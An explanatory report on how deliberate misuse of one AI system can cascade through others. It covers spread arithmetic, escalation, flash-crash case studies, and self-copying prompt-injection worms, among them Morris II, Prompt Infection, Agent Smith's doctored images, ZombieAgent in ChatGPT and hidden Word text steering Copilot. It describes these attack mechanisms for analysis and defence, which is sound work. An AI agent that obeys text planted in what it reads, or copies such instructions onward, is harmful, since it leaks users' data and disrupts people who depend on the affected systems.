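# How one person's misuse of AI can spread through other AI systems: cascades, containment and responsibility

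## What a cascade between AI systems is, and when it grows

A cascade between AI systems is a chain in which one system's output changes what other systems do, and their outputs change others in turn. Such chains became a practical concern once companies began to deploy *AI agents*, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools such as email, files, code or payments. An agent that reads a supplier's email and places an order may well be reading text that another firm's agent wrote. This report is about cascades that begin when someone deliberately misuses or deceives an AI system. No documented event yet shows every part of such a cascade at full scale, though market crashes, experiments and computer intrusions each show some parts.

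An invented case has most of them. A fraudster emails a medical wholesaler an invoice containing an instruction, meant for software rather than a clerk, to pay a supplier through a new account. The wholesaler's AI assistant, which summarises incoming post, mistakes the instruction for a genuine request and copies it into a note to the haulage company that delivers the goods. The haulier's agent has no access to the wholesaler's payments, but it has a standing order to keep supplier records consistent. It therefore acts on the request in a way it can, by marking the supplier's old record as invalid and cancelling every delivery booked under it. Forty pharmacies run short of insulin, and the fraudster gets none of the money he wanted.

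The fraudster is the *initiator*, the person, group or state whose deliberate misuse starts the chain. The planted text is a *prompt injection*, text that someone places in material an AI system reads and that the system then obeys as if it were an instruction. The haulier's agent shows *adaptation*, a change in a system's behaviour in response to what other systems do. Here the change happens within one task, but it can also come through later training. The cancelled deliveries are *emergent behaviour*, group behaviour that no one specified and that did not appear in tests of each system alone.

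Researchers define that last term more or less strictly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls a behaviour emergent when the whole exhibits it but no part does when viewed individually. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also requires that the behaviour cannot be deduced or explained from the single components. An investigator who read both firms' instructions afterwards could explain the insulin shortage well enough, so it would probably fail the stricter definition. The looser definition is more useful here because it can be tested by running each agent alone, then running them together, and comparing the results.

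*Containment* means limiting how far a cascade spreads once it has begun. *Tracing* means using evidence to establish which person and which system did what, and *responsibility* is the legal or moral judgement that follows. All three are harder when the cascade passes through an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer cannot switch it off.

### Three mechanisms and their evidence

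A cascade can move between AI systems in three ways. In *spread*, an instruction or program passes from one system to others. In *escalation*, systems respond to each other's actions with stronger ones. In *coordination*, systems share information or divide work towards a common end, whether or not anyone told them to. One event may involve all three, but each needs its own proof.

To show that an instruction spread, an investigator needs to find it, or a recognisable version of it, in what the second system received, and then show that the second system acted on it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, separate the same two conditions, a path along which text can travel and a recipient that adopts what arrives. They also warn that similar behaviour among agents does not always mean that something spread between them. Many agents may turn up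 on the same message board because one passed the address to the others, because they had the same task inputs, or because they found the board independently. Rerunning the recipient without the message helps to distinguish between these explanations.

Two systems are escalating against each other only if each one's move follows the other's and exceeds it, and if holding one system fixed makes the other's moves subside. Without that last check, two trading programs that both react to the same bad news look the same as two that react to each other.

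Coordination is probably the hardest to establish, because similar behaviour has many innocent causes. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that a shared model, prompt or source of evidence can produce agreement without any exchange. Better evidence of coordination would be a channel between the systems, messages sent over it, and a division of labour that stops when someone closes the channel.

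Testing each system alone can miss all of this. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model had learned a sound rule. The same report describes a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an adversary divided the work of producing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

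Testing each agent more thoroughly may not close the gap. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal construction of pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents in a sandbox, in the configuration they will have in use, and letting them interact over many rounds, because such failures often take time to appear.

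### The arithmetic of spread

Whether spread can grow depends on the *reproduction number*, R, a quantity from epidemiology. It is the average number of further systems that each affected system affects. For AI agents it is a product of three factors:

R = systems written to × share read by an agent able to write onward × share of those that obey

Suppose each affected agent writes to 8 other systems. A quarter of those systems have an agent that reads the message and can write to other systems, and 40% of those agents obey it. Then R = 8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first system affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and the next step adds 0.512. The chain eventually dies out, after affecting an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 systems, including the first.

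If 60% obey and nothing else changes, R becomes 1.2. Each step is then larger on average than the last, and the sum is limited only by the number of systems in existence. Growth is still far from certain, because the early steps depend on chance. In a Poisson model, the number of systems that each one affects varies randomly around the average, as counts of independent rare events do. A chain dies out only if every branch it starts also dies out, so the probability q of dying out must satisfy q = e^(R(q − 1)). For R = 1.2, q ≈ 0.69, so about 69% of chains die out early even though R is above 1. Someone who can start ten independent chains has about a 98% chance that at least one keeps growing.

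Chains die out even more often when spread is uneven. In simulated agent populations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 53% of 318 affected agents passed nothing on, while the most prolific fifth accounted for 69% of all transmissions. If a few agents do most of the spreading, a chain usually dies out before it reaches one of them. For example, if transmissions per agent follow a strongly uneven distribution (a negative binomial with dispersion 0.5), about 89% of chains die out at the same R of 1.2. So a firm that has seen nine attempts die out has learned little about whether its R is below 1.

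The same threshold appears in other settings. *Mind Viruses* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that if each contact has probability p of passing an idea on, the idea tends to grow once agents meet more than 1/p others. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the threshold to agents that launch copies of themselves, where R is the number of attempts per agent times the share that a gatekeeper approves. With 8 attempts per agent, no population escaped at R = 0.9. At R = 1.1, 21% escaped even though the gatekeeper refused about 86% of requests.

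The share of agents that obey is the easiest factor to misjudge. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks under different conditions. On ordinary work, the four model configurations in their main comparison carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When the same agents were given half-finished work already heading towards the prohibited action, the figure was 40–95%. In the example above, each affected agent exposes two others that can write onward, so these rates would give an R of at most 0.1 for ordinary work and 0.8 to 1.9 for the half-finished work. These values are only illustrative, because the experiment counted harmful acts by a single recipient under a constructed history and did not measure onward passing. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an autonomous cascade.

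The model also accounts for time. An affected agent keeps writing until it corrects itself or someone isolates it, so faster clean-up lowers R even when the attack stays the same. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a reproduction number of 21–32, but this figure combines measured success rates with two assumptions: five contacts per agent and a 5% chance of clean-up in each cycle. With a 50% chance of clean-up, the same formula gives about 1.6–2.4, which is still above 1. R depends on both the attack and the deployment, so a figure from one network should not be applied to another without new measurements.

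A single average is not always enough to tell whether a cascade will grow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses made-up values to illustrate this with two classes of agent, networked and relatively isolated. Each networked agent affects an average of 0.75 networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, and each isolated agent affects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Spread within either class is below 1, but because each class also affects the other, the combined number (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix) is 1.09. If two firms each ran one class and measured spread only within their own systems, both could measure accurately and conclude that a cascade would die out, when it would grow across the two firms together.

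### Escalation, and what adaptation does to the sums

Escalation has a similar threshold. If the first move has size 1 and each response is g times as strong as the move it answers, the total is 1 + g + g² + …, which stays finite only if g is below 1. At g = 0.8, the exchange adds up to 5 times the opening move. At g = 1.2, the tenth response alone is about 6 times the opening move, and the total keeps growing until somebody intervenes or runs out of resources. Chance matters less than it does in spread, because two systems with fixed rules and g above 1 will escalate every time.

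A harmless case from 2011, which Hammond and colleagues mention in a footnote, shows how ordinary such rules can look. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's price changes until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one program always charged 0.99 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.25 times the first's. Each full round would multiply the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book would pass $24 million after about sixty rounds, even though one program undercut the other in every round.

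Both formulas assume that the multiplier, R, stays constant. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of harmful code among coding agents, explicitly assumes that its rates are the same in every round and for every affected item. But R can change as people and agents adapt. An initiator who sees a chain failing can change the message, defenders can cut connections, and agents may become more or less willing to comply as they see what others have done. When R changes at each step, the expected number of newly affected systems is the product of all the R values so far. If 100 chains start at R = 0.8, about 51 newly affected systems are expected at the third step. If a reworded message then raises R to 1.2, the number is back above 100 four steps later. If R had risen only after twenty steps, the increase would have started from about one newly affected system.

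R can also change when nobody adjusts anything. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it fell below 1 as unaffected agents ran out, so an R measured late in an outbreak understates how readily the same attack would spread among agents it hasn't yet reached. A measured R describes conditions at one moment and is a poor forecast if anyone involved is learning.

### Hammond and colleagues' map of the risks

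Coordination has no comparable formula. The broadest attempt to place all three mechanisms in one scheme is the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues. It has three failure modes, sorted by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate, and seven risk factors that make those failures more likely. It does not sort by intent, so the right-hand column below adds that.

| | Meaning | What a malicious start adds |
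|---|---|---|
| **Failure modes** | | |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same aim fail to align their actions | Little; well-meaning agents manage it unaided |
| Conflict | Agents with different aims miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none | A provocation, real or forged, that draws retaliation |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete or check each other | A corrupted member that works on the rest |
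| **Risk factors** | | |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know what others do not | Lies that the recipient cannot check |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or links change the whole group | A well-chosen point of entry |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour certain traits | Little at first; poisoned training data later |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to each other form feedback loops | A push at the moment when a loop is ready to run |
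| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or cannot get out of them | A false alarm that triggers an automatic response |
| Emergent agency | Goals or capabilities appear only in the group | Deliberate assembly of harmless parts |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents bring new methods of attack and new targets | An adversary is the usual starting point |

A malicious start probably does most to worsen problems with multi-agent security, network effects and destabilising dynamics. In each, someone who knows the system can choose where or when to interfere, whereas the place and timing of an accident are left to chance. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 study, which did not involve AI, in which consumers could cause blackouts in a power grid by coordinating false information about energy use. Information also degrades as it passes through a network, even when nobody tampers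 with it. When the same researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles, the share of factual questions that could be answered correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An initiator's message would degrade in the same way, which may weaken it or, as with the haulier, turn it into something else.

Emergent agency is the risk factor with the weakest support. It is the only one for which the report offers no case study, and the report describes the subject as "necessarily quite speculative". The Jones experiment comes closest to an example, but a human did the planning in it.

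### Whether this is a new kind of risk

Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. A sceptic can argue that this rule, applied strictly, would exclude much of what people now call cascades. Software that mistakes data for a command is an old kind of flaw, and worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, crossed networks long before language models existed. Distrusting outside input, giving each program few privileges and keeping networks apart are familiar remedies. The sceptic could cite Wu and colleagues, who report that under one popular testing tool's default settings, two supposedly separate environments could read each other's data, and that switching off the receiver's network access stopped this. *Pandora's Toolbox* adds theoretical support by observing that a system of agents, seen whole, is "just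 a *bigger* agent", and that the paper's results about single agents carry over to such systems.

That last point concedes less than it seems to. In the paper's finite model, if a checker may have to follow n steps for one agent, it may have to follow n^k steps for k agents, so a check that is feasible for one agent soon becomes impractical for a group. Testing the bigger agent is also difficult because nobody owns it. The wholesaler, for example, cannot run tests on the haulier's software. Defenders of the new category also point to adaptation. Hammond and colleagues argue that botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, follow static strategies or wait for human direction, whereas AI agents could replan and divide up tasks as they go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and describes failures that arise from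 interaction alone, without a faulty agent or an outside attacker, which safeguards on single agents cannot fully capture.

Experiments could settle much of this. Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents and running the case again. In the invented example, that means giving the fraudster's email straight to the haulier's agent. If the agent cancels the deliveries just as often, the harm is *inherited*, and the sceptic is right that it comes from an ordinary weakness in an agent that happened to be part of a group. If it cancels them less often, the interaction *amplified* a known flaw. If it never cancels them, the harm was *composition-induced*, and repairing agents one at a time would not reliably have caught it. The test does not work for collusion, which cannot exist without a relation between agents, so the comparison there has to keep the group together and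 vary something else. Another possible test is to fix every agent until it passes its own security checks, reconnect them all, and see whether the cascade returns.

Few studies have made such comparisons. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works on evaluation and list isolating interaction effects as an open problem, although they credit one study with proper controls, which split malicious prompts into fragments and tested them separately and then together. On present evidence, the sceptic has a fair case about spread, because the underlying flaw is usually familiar and the interaction mainly extends its reach. The case is much weaker for escalation. Neither of the two pricing programs on Amazon had a security hole, so patching their defences would not have lowered the book's price.

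## Two market crashes linked to human deception: 2010 and 2013

Financial markets provide the best-documented cases of automated systems reacting to one another after a human act. On the day of the 2010 crash, a London trader was deceiving the market, though experts dispute how much of the crash he caused. In 2013, hackers set off a much smaller fall with a false news report. The systems in both crashes were trading algorithms, programs that buy and sell by set rules. Unlike today's AI agents, they could not read an email or plan a task. The crashes are therefore evidence of how automated reactions escalate and how a false signal enters a chain of them, but not of how instructions spread from system to system.

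### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The crash of May 6, 2010 began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000, and all trading in it took place on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). That afternoon, share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell a further 5–6% in minutes and rebounded almost as fast. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

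At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the joint report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and keep little of what they buy for long. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

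After several minutes, the high-frequency firms began selling what they had bought, so they were competing with the mutual fund's program for the remaining buyers. They also traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which researchers nicknamed "hot potato" trading. This added a lot of trading volume, but it didn't move the contracts to anyone who wanted to keep them.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down by 12.75 index points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually 0.25 points, had widened to 6.5 points.

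A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through until an auction set a new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, and the E-mini then rose by more than 40 points.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level, and these orders reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop, and most securities had returned to normal prices.

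### How the feedback loop worked

The program's rule assumed that high trading volume meant the market could absorb more selling. That is reasonable when the volume comes from new buyers, but on 6 May much of it came from firms reselling the same contracts. The loop ran as follows:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency firms bought many of them.
2. Those firms soon held as much as they were willing to hold and resold, often to each other.
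3. The resales raised the volume figure, so the program sold more in the next minute.
4. As the price fell, buyers withdrew, and each further sale moved the price more.
5. Lower prices set off stop-loss orders, which added to the selling.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the third step could have been. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands n times within a minute. Each sale would lead the program to sell another 0.09n contracts in the next minute, so the escalation factor g is 0.09n. It exceeds 1 only if every contract changes hands more than eleven times. At five times, g is 0.45, and the program sells about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 1.8 times as fast as it would without the resales. The values of n are invented, but they suggest that the volume rule alone would have sped up the selling without making it grow indefinitely. The loss of buyers probably contributed more to the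 crash. The 1,100 contracts sold in the last half-second were only about 3% of what the program had already sold.

Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classified traders by their behaviour on the earlier days, then looked for changes on 6 May. As prices collapsed, the statistical relationship between holdings and price movements stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for a less active group that the researchers call Market Makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while 75,000 were on offer. So the crash did not require the fastest programs to adapt or malfunction, and a test of one on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong.

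The damage spread to other markets partly through arbitrage, and may also have spread through traders' caution. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises an explanation by Cespa and Foucault, in which thin trading in one market makes its price a less reliable guide to value. Traders who rely on that price in a related market become more cautious, so trading there thins out too.

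The pause is the best evidence that this loop, rather than bad news, drove the final plunge. The fall stopped after a five-second pause, which is too short for the outlook of 500 companies to improve. But this is only one event, and buyers might have been about to return anyway.

The mutual fund's role is disputed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that regulators had singled out a firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51. The firm, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades were disruptive. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never placed orders designed to execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's trading, found that half its orders were designed to do so. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton pointed to worrying economic news from Europe as well as the sell order, and concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010)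 that there was "no one culprit".

### Navinder Sarao's part

*Spoofing* means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they execute, so that other traders see supply or demand that does not exist. Navinder Sarao did this from his parents' house near Heathrow airport, using software programmers had built for him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) records what he admitted. Many traders use automated systems that look for an imbalance between buy and sell orders, so he deceived software as well as people. This resembles prompt injection, although his orders contained no instructions.

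On 6 May his main program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Its false sell orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini order book. By the time he cancelled them, they almost equalled all the buy orders. Over the whole day the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. He also placed 135 other large sell orders between 1:33 and 2:45.

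The government's argument that Sarao contributed to the crash has two steps. The court found that he helped create an extreme imbalance in the order book. It then cited the regulators' preliminary finding that such an imbalance contributed to the loss of buyers, and that this loss, together with other events, led to the crash. Neither step was tested at trial. Sarao accepted the findings in a settlement that also barred him from publicly denying them.

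Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used detailed trading data to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title as Kirilenko's. They blamed market conditions combined with a large sell order carried out in an especially disruptive way. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes them as calling it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They also thought he could not have foreseen it.

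Other academic work gives the government some indirect support. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash, a sign that traders who supply liquidity were at unusual risk of losing to better-informed ones. So the market was already fragile while Sarao's program was running. But their measure uses completed trades, and his orders rarely traded, so it cannot show that he caused the fragility.

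The court's own figures make it hard to treat him as the main cause. His biggest orders were gone about five minutes before the low, although some smaller ones continued until around the low. He switched the same program on 3,653 times over several years, and the price fell by an average of slightly more than one tick (0.25 points) while it was active. On 6 May, the price fell 51 ticks in the final half-second of the decline alone. But the program ran for unusually long that day, and downward pressure that has little effect in a calm market can have more in a fragile one. He probably weakened the market somewhat before the mutual fund began to sell, but none of this evidence reliably measures how much he contributed to the crash.

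A link to the crash could have lengthened Sarao's sentence, because US sentencing guidelines take account of reasonably foreseeable financial harm, according to World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?*. After his arrest in April 2015, he spent four months in a London jail. He then fought extradition for a year, as Greenberg Traurig (2016) recounts, before pleading guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports civil sanctions of more than $38 million, about a third of it repayment of profits, and a permanent trading ban.

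The original 22 criminal charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention and no further time in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), she cited his acceptance of responsibility, his agreement to forfeit almost $13 million and his help with other investigations. Both convictions were for the deception, so the court did not have to decide how much of the crash he had caused.

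### 23 April 2013: a false report from a trusted account

The 2013 crash has a much clearer start. At 1:07 p.m. hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The account had nearly two million followers. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) says that the attack followed phishing attempts, which are messages meant to trick staff into giving up access. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the report never appeared on AP's own news wire, so checking there could have given people a reason to doubt it.

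The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013) gives a slightly lower low of 14,548.58 at 1:10 and reports that the index had recovered by 1:13. AP announced the hack through another account within minutes, and the White House confirmed that the president was unhurt. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. *Fake AP tweet latest hacking claimed by pro-Assad 'army'* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the group boasted of causing "some chaos" and a fall in share prices.

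The usual explanation is that trading algorithms scanned the post and sold. The speed of the fall is consistent with this, but an index chart cannot show who or what was selling. Some programs may have reacted to the post, others only to falling prices, and people may have sold too. Only the programs that sold because others had sold would have been part of a cascade.

Any feedback loop in 2013 was too weak to keep prices falling once the false report was corrected. No market-wide halt stopped the fall, which at 1% was far too small to trigger one. The 2013 crash is therefore good evidence that a deliberate lie can move an automated market, but weak evidence that automated systems can escalate against each other. The 2010 crash is good evidence of that escalation, but weak evidence that a lie can move the market.

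### Trading pauses since 2010

Stop Logic worked on the E-mini in 2010, but many shares kept falling afterwards, so later safeguards cover more of the market. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was preparing pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. They block trades too far above or below a share's recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the threshold for market-wide halts, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes. A second halt follows at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

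CME also linked some of its own markets. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes how a sudden move in a futures contract pauses both the contract and its related options. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the futures resume, which gives traders time to enter new prices. In 2010, a pause in one market left connected markets open. Linking the pauses addresses that weakness only for products on the same exchange.

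These measures have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses, mainly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. So many pauses in funds and shares at different times made it harder for traders to value the funds, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. A pause can break a feedback loop, as one seems to have done in 2010, but traders may still have good reason to sell afterwards. Market-wide halts on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, gave traders time to think, but prices kept falling over the following days because the bad news was real.

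### Why AI agents would be harder to stop and trace

A cascade in the E-mini was unusually easy to stop because every trade passed through one platform. CME could halt all E-mini trading at once without knowing which program was at fault. AI agents at different firms, however, communicate through email, shared files and many other channels, and no operator can pause all of them. In the invented case of the wholesaler and the haulier, each firm could have stopped only its own agent.

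It was also an unusually easy place to investigate. CME's records gave the price, quantity, time to the nearest second, and buyer's and seller's accounts for every trade, and numbered trades within the same second in order. One regulator, the CFTC, could examine them all, but it still didn't file its complaint against Sarao until almost five years after the crash. Once the selling reached shares, it involved other exchanges and a second regulator. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports Aldrich and colleagues' warning that nobody can fully reconstruct the market's events. Trading records show what a program did and when, but not always which signal it was responding to.

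That last problem would be worse with language-model agents. A trading algorithm can only place, change and cancel orders, which investigators can count and compare. An agent can respond to a message by rewording it, acting on part of it or doing something its sender never mentioned, and the evidence may be spread across several companies' private logs. The consequences may also be harder to undo. In 2010 prices recovered within the hour and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades, but if a failure among agents left a pharmacy without insulin, the pharmacy would need a new delivery.

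## Instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next

AI agents built on language models can pass instructions to one another because they read and write ordinary text. The trading algorithms in the 2010 and 2013 crashes could pass on selling pressure but not instructions. A prompt injection becomes self-copying when an agent reads it, obeys it and reproduces it somewhere another agent will read. The attacker wants each agent to do something harmful, such as sending out private data, and to copy the text again. Researchers have produced such text since 2024, first in experimental set-ups and later in widely used products. The evidence comes from their tests rather than from attackers.

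### What copying requires

An instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next only under three conditions. The agent must read text that an outsider can influence, such as email, web pages or shared files. It must have permission to write somewhere that other people's systems read. The reader must then be another agent, or a person who passes the text to one. An assistant that summarises email for its owner and cannot send anything may produce a distorted summary, but the planted text spreads no further unless the owner forwards it.

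An assistant that answers email has to read untrusted text and send messages to other people, so its owner can't remove either condition without losing most of its usefulness. The remaining condition depends on other people. If the share of a firm's correspondents who use such assistants doubles, the reproduction number R doubles too. A deployment that was safe one year can therefore become unsafe the next, even if the firm changes nothing in its own system.

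The instruction also has to reach the next agent with its request to be copied intact. An agent that paraphrases what it reads may drop that request, which ends the chain even if the agent obeyed everything else. Exact quotation prevents this, and it doesn't look suspicious because ordinary email programs quote the earlier message in every reply.

### Morris II and Prompt Infection

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes the first worm of this kind, built in a laboratory and named Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. The researchers attacked email assistants that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents, in this case past emails, for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes.

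The planted message arrives as an ordinary email, and the assistant stores it. When the user later replies to someone, a search retrieves the planted message as background, and the assistant includes the instruction in the reply it writes. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process can start again. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes a second version in which the assistant passes the text on immediately after processing it. In the researchers' tests, the worm extracted social security numbers and credit card details. An early abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, presents Morris II as the first worm designed to target "GenAI ecosystems", meaning connected applications that run on generative models.

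A planted message can go on producing copies for as long as it is stored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant writes 20 replies a day, each to a different person, and the planted message ends up in 2% of them. If one recipient in ten has a similar assistant, and half of those assistants obey the message, it affects an average of 0.02 new assistants a day. If the store deletes messages after 30 days, R is 0.6 and the chain dies out. If it keeps them for 90 days, R is 1.8 and the chain can grow. A firm could change its retention period without changing the model.

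Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied teams of agents that share one piece of work, rather than separate people's assistants. One agent in a team may read documents while another writes code or sends messages. Lee and Tiwari found that a self-copying instruction could pass from agent to agent even when the agents did not see all of each other's communications. The planted text gave each agent a task based on its tools and carried along the information collected so far. An agent that could read private files but not send them out could therefore help another agent steal them. Lee and Tiwari also proposed labelling messages from other agents so that the recipient does not mistake them for a user's request, and reported that this substantially reduced spread when combined with other safeguards.

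### Agent Smith and the infection equation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a picture instead of text. Models that accept images can react to patterns too faint for people to notice, so a doctored picture can act as a hidden instruction. The researchers simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and placed one doctored picture in one agent's memory. In each round, one agent in each pair asked a question and sent along a picture it picked from its memory. The other agent answered, stored the picture and could send it on in a later round.

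The model of spread needs three quantities. The share of agents that carry the picture is p. The transmission rate β (beta) is the probability that a carrier passes the picture to a partner that does not yet have it, in a round where the carrier asks and the partner answers. The recovery rate γ (gamma) is the probability that a carrier stops being one during a round. The share of carriers then changes according to

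dp/dt = βp(1 − p)/2 − γp

Each part of the equation follows from how the agents are paired. An agent picked at random is an answerer half the time. It lacks the picture with probability 1 − p, and its partner carries the picture with probability p. Multiplying these three probabilities by β gives the share of agents newly affected in each round, βp(1 − p)/2. The share that recovers is γp.

At the start almost no agents carry the picture, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the equation simplifies to dp/dt ≈ (β/2 − γ)p. The number of carriers grows if β > 2γ; otherwise the picture disappears. This threshold is equivalent to R = 1, because a carrier passes the picture on β/2 times per round and remains a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, which gives R = β/(2γ). Above the threshold, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, where new cases and recoveries balance.

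With invented values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the share of carriers eventually settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. Early growth is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per round. Starting from one agent in a million, the picture reaches half its final level after about 45 rounds and 70% of all agents after about 54. A population of ten million would need only about eight more rounds, because early growth is exponential. An observer would see very little for most of that time, since fewer than one agent in a hundred carries the picture after 30 rounds.

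Halving β to 0.4 would not stop the spread, because R would still be 2 and half the agents would end up as carriers. Raising γ to 0.5 while leaving β at 0.8 would lower R to 0.8, and the number of carriers would then shrink by about a tenth each round.

The equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Agents at real firms write mostly to a fixed set of partners, so most of a carrier's contacts soon have the text already, and growth slows earlier than the equation predicts. Shared files and popular code repositories speed up the spread, because many agents read the same copy.

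### Two commercial products

In September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware told OpenAI about a set of flaws in ChatGPT that he named ZombieAgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the flaws could leak data from connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, and the victim only had to ask ChatGPT for help with email. OpenAI had strengthened its defences after an earlier Radware finding, but Babo found a way round them.

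Radware identified four uses for the ZombieAgent flaws, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. One was to spread the planted text further through the victim's inbox, and another was to keep an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. ZombieAgent therefore shows that a product in everyday use met the conditions for instructions to copy themselves. It provides no measured rate of transmission and no evidence of how long a chain would have lasted.

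Håkon Måløy, a security researcher, showed that text invisible to human readers in a Word document could direct Microsoft's Copilot assistant when somebody used the document as a source. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) explains that Copilot follows the hidden instructions and also copies them into the new file. If a colleague then uses that file as a template, Copilot follows and copies the instructions again. In this way, a doctored market analysis from the internet could distort a financial report and later reports based on it.

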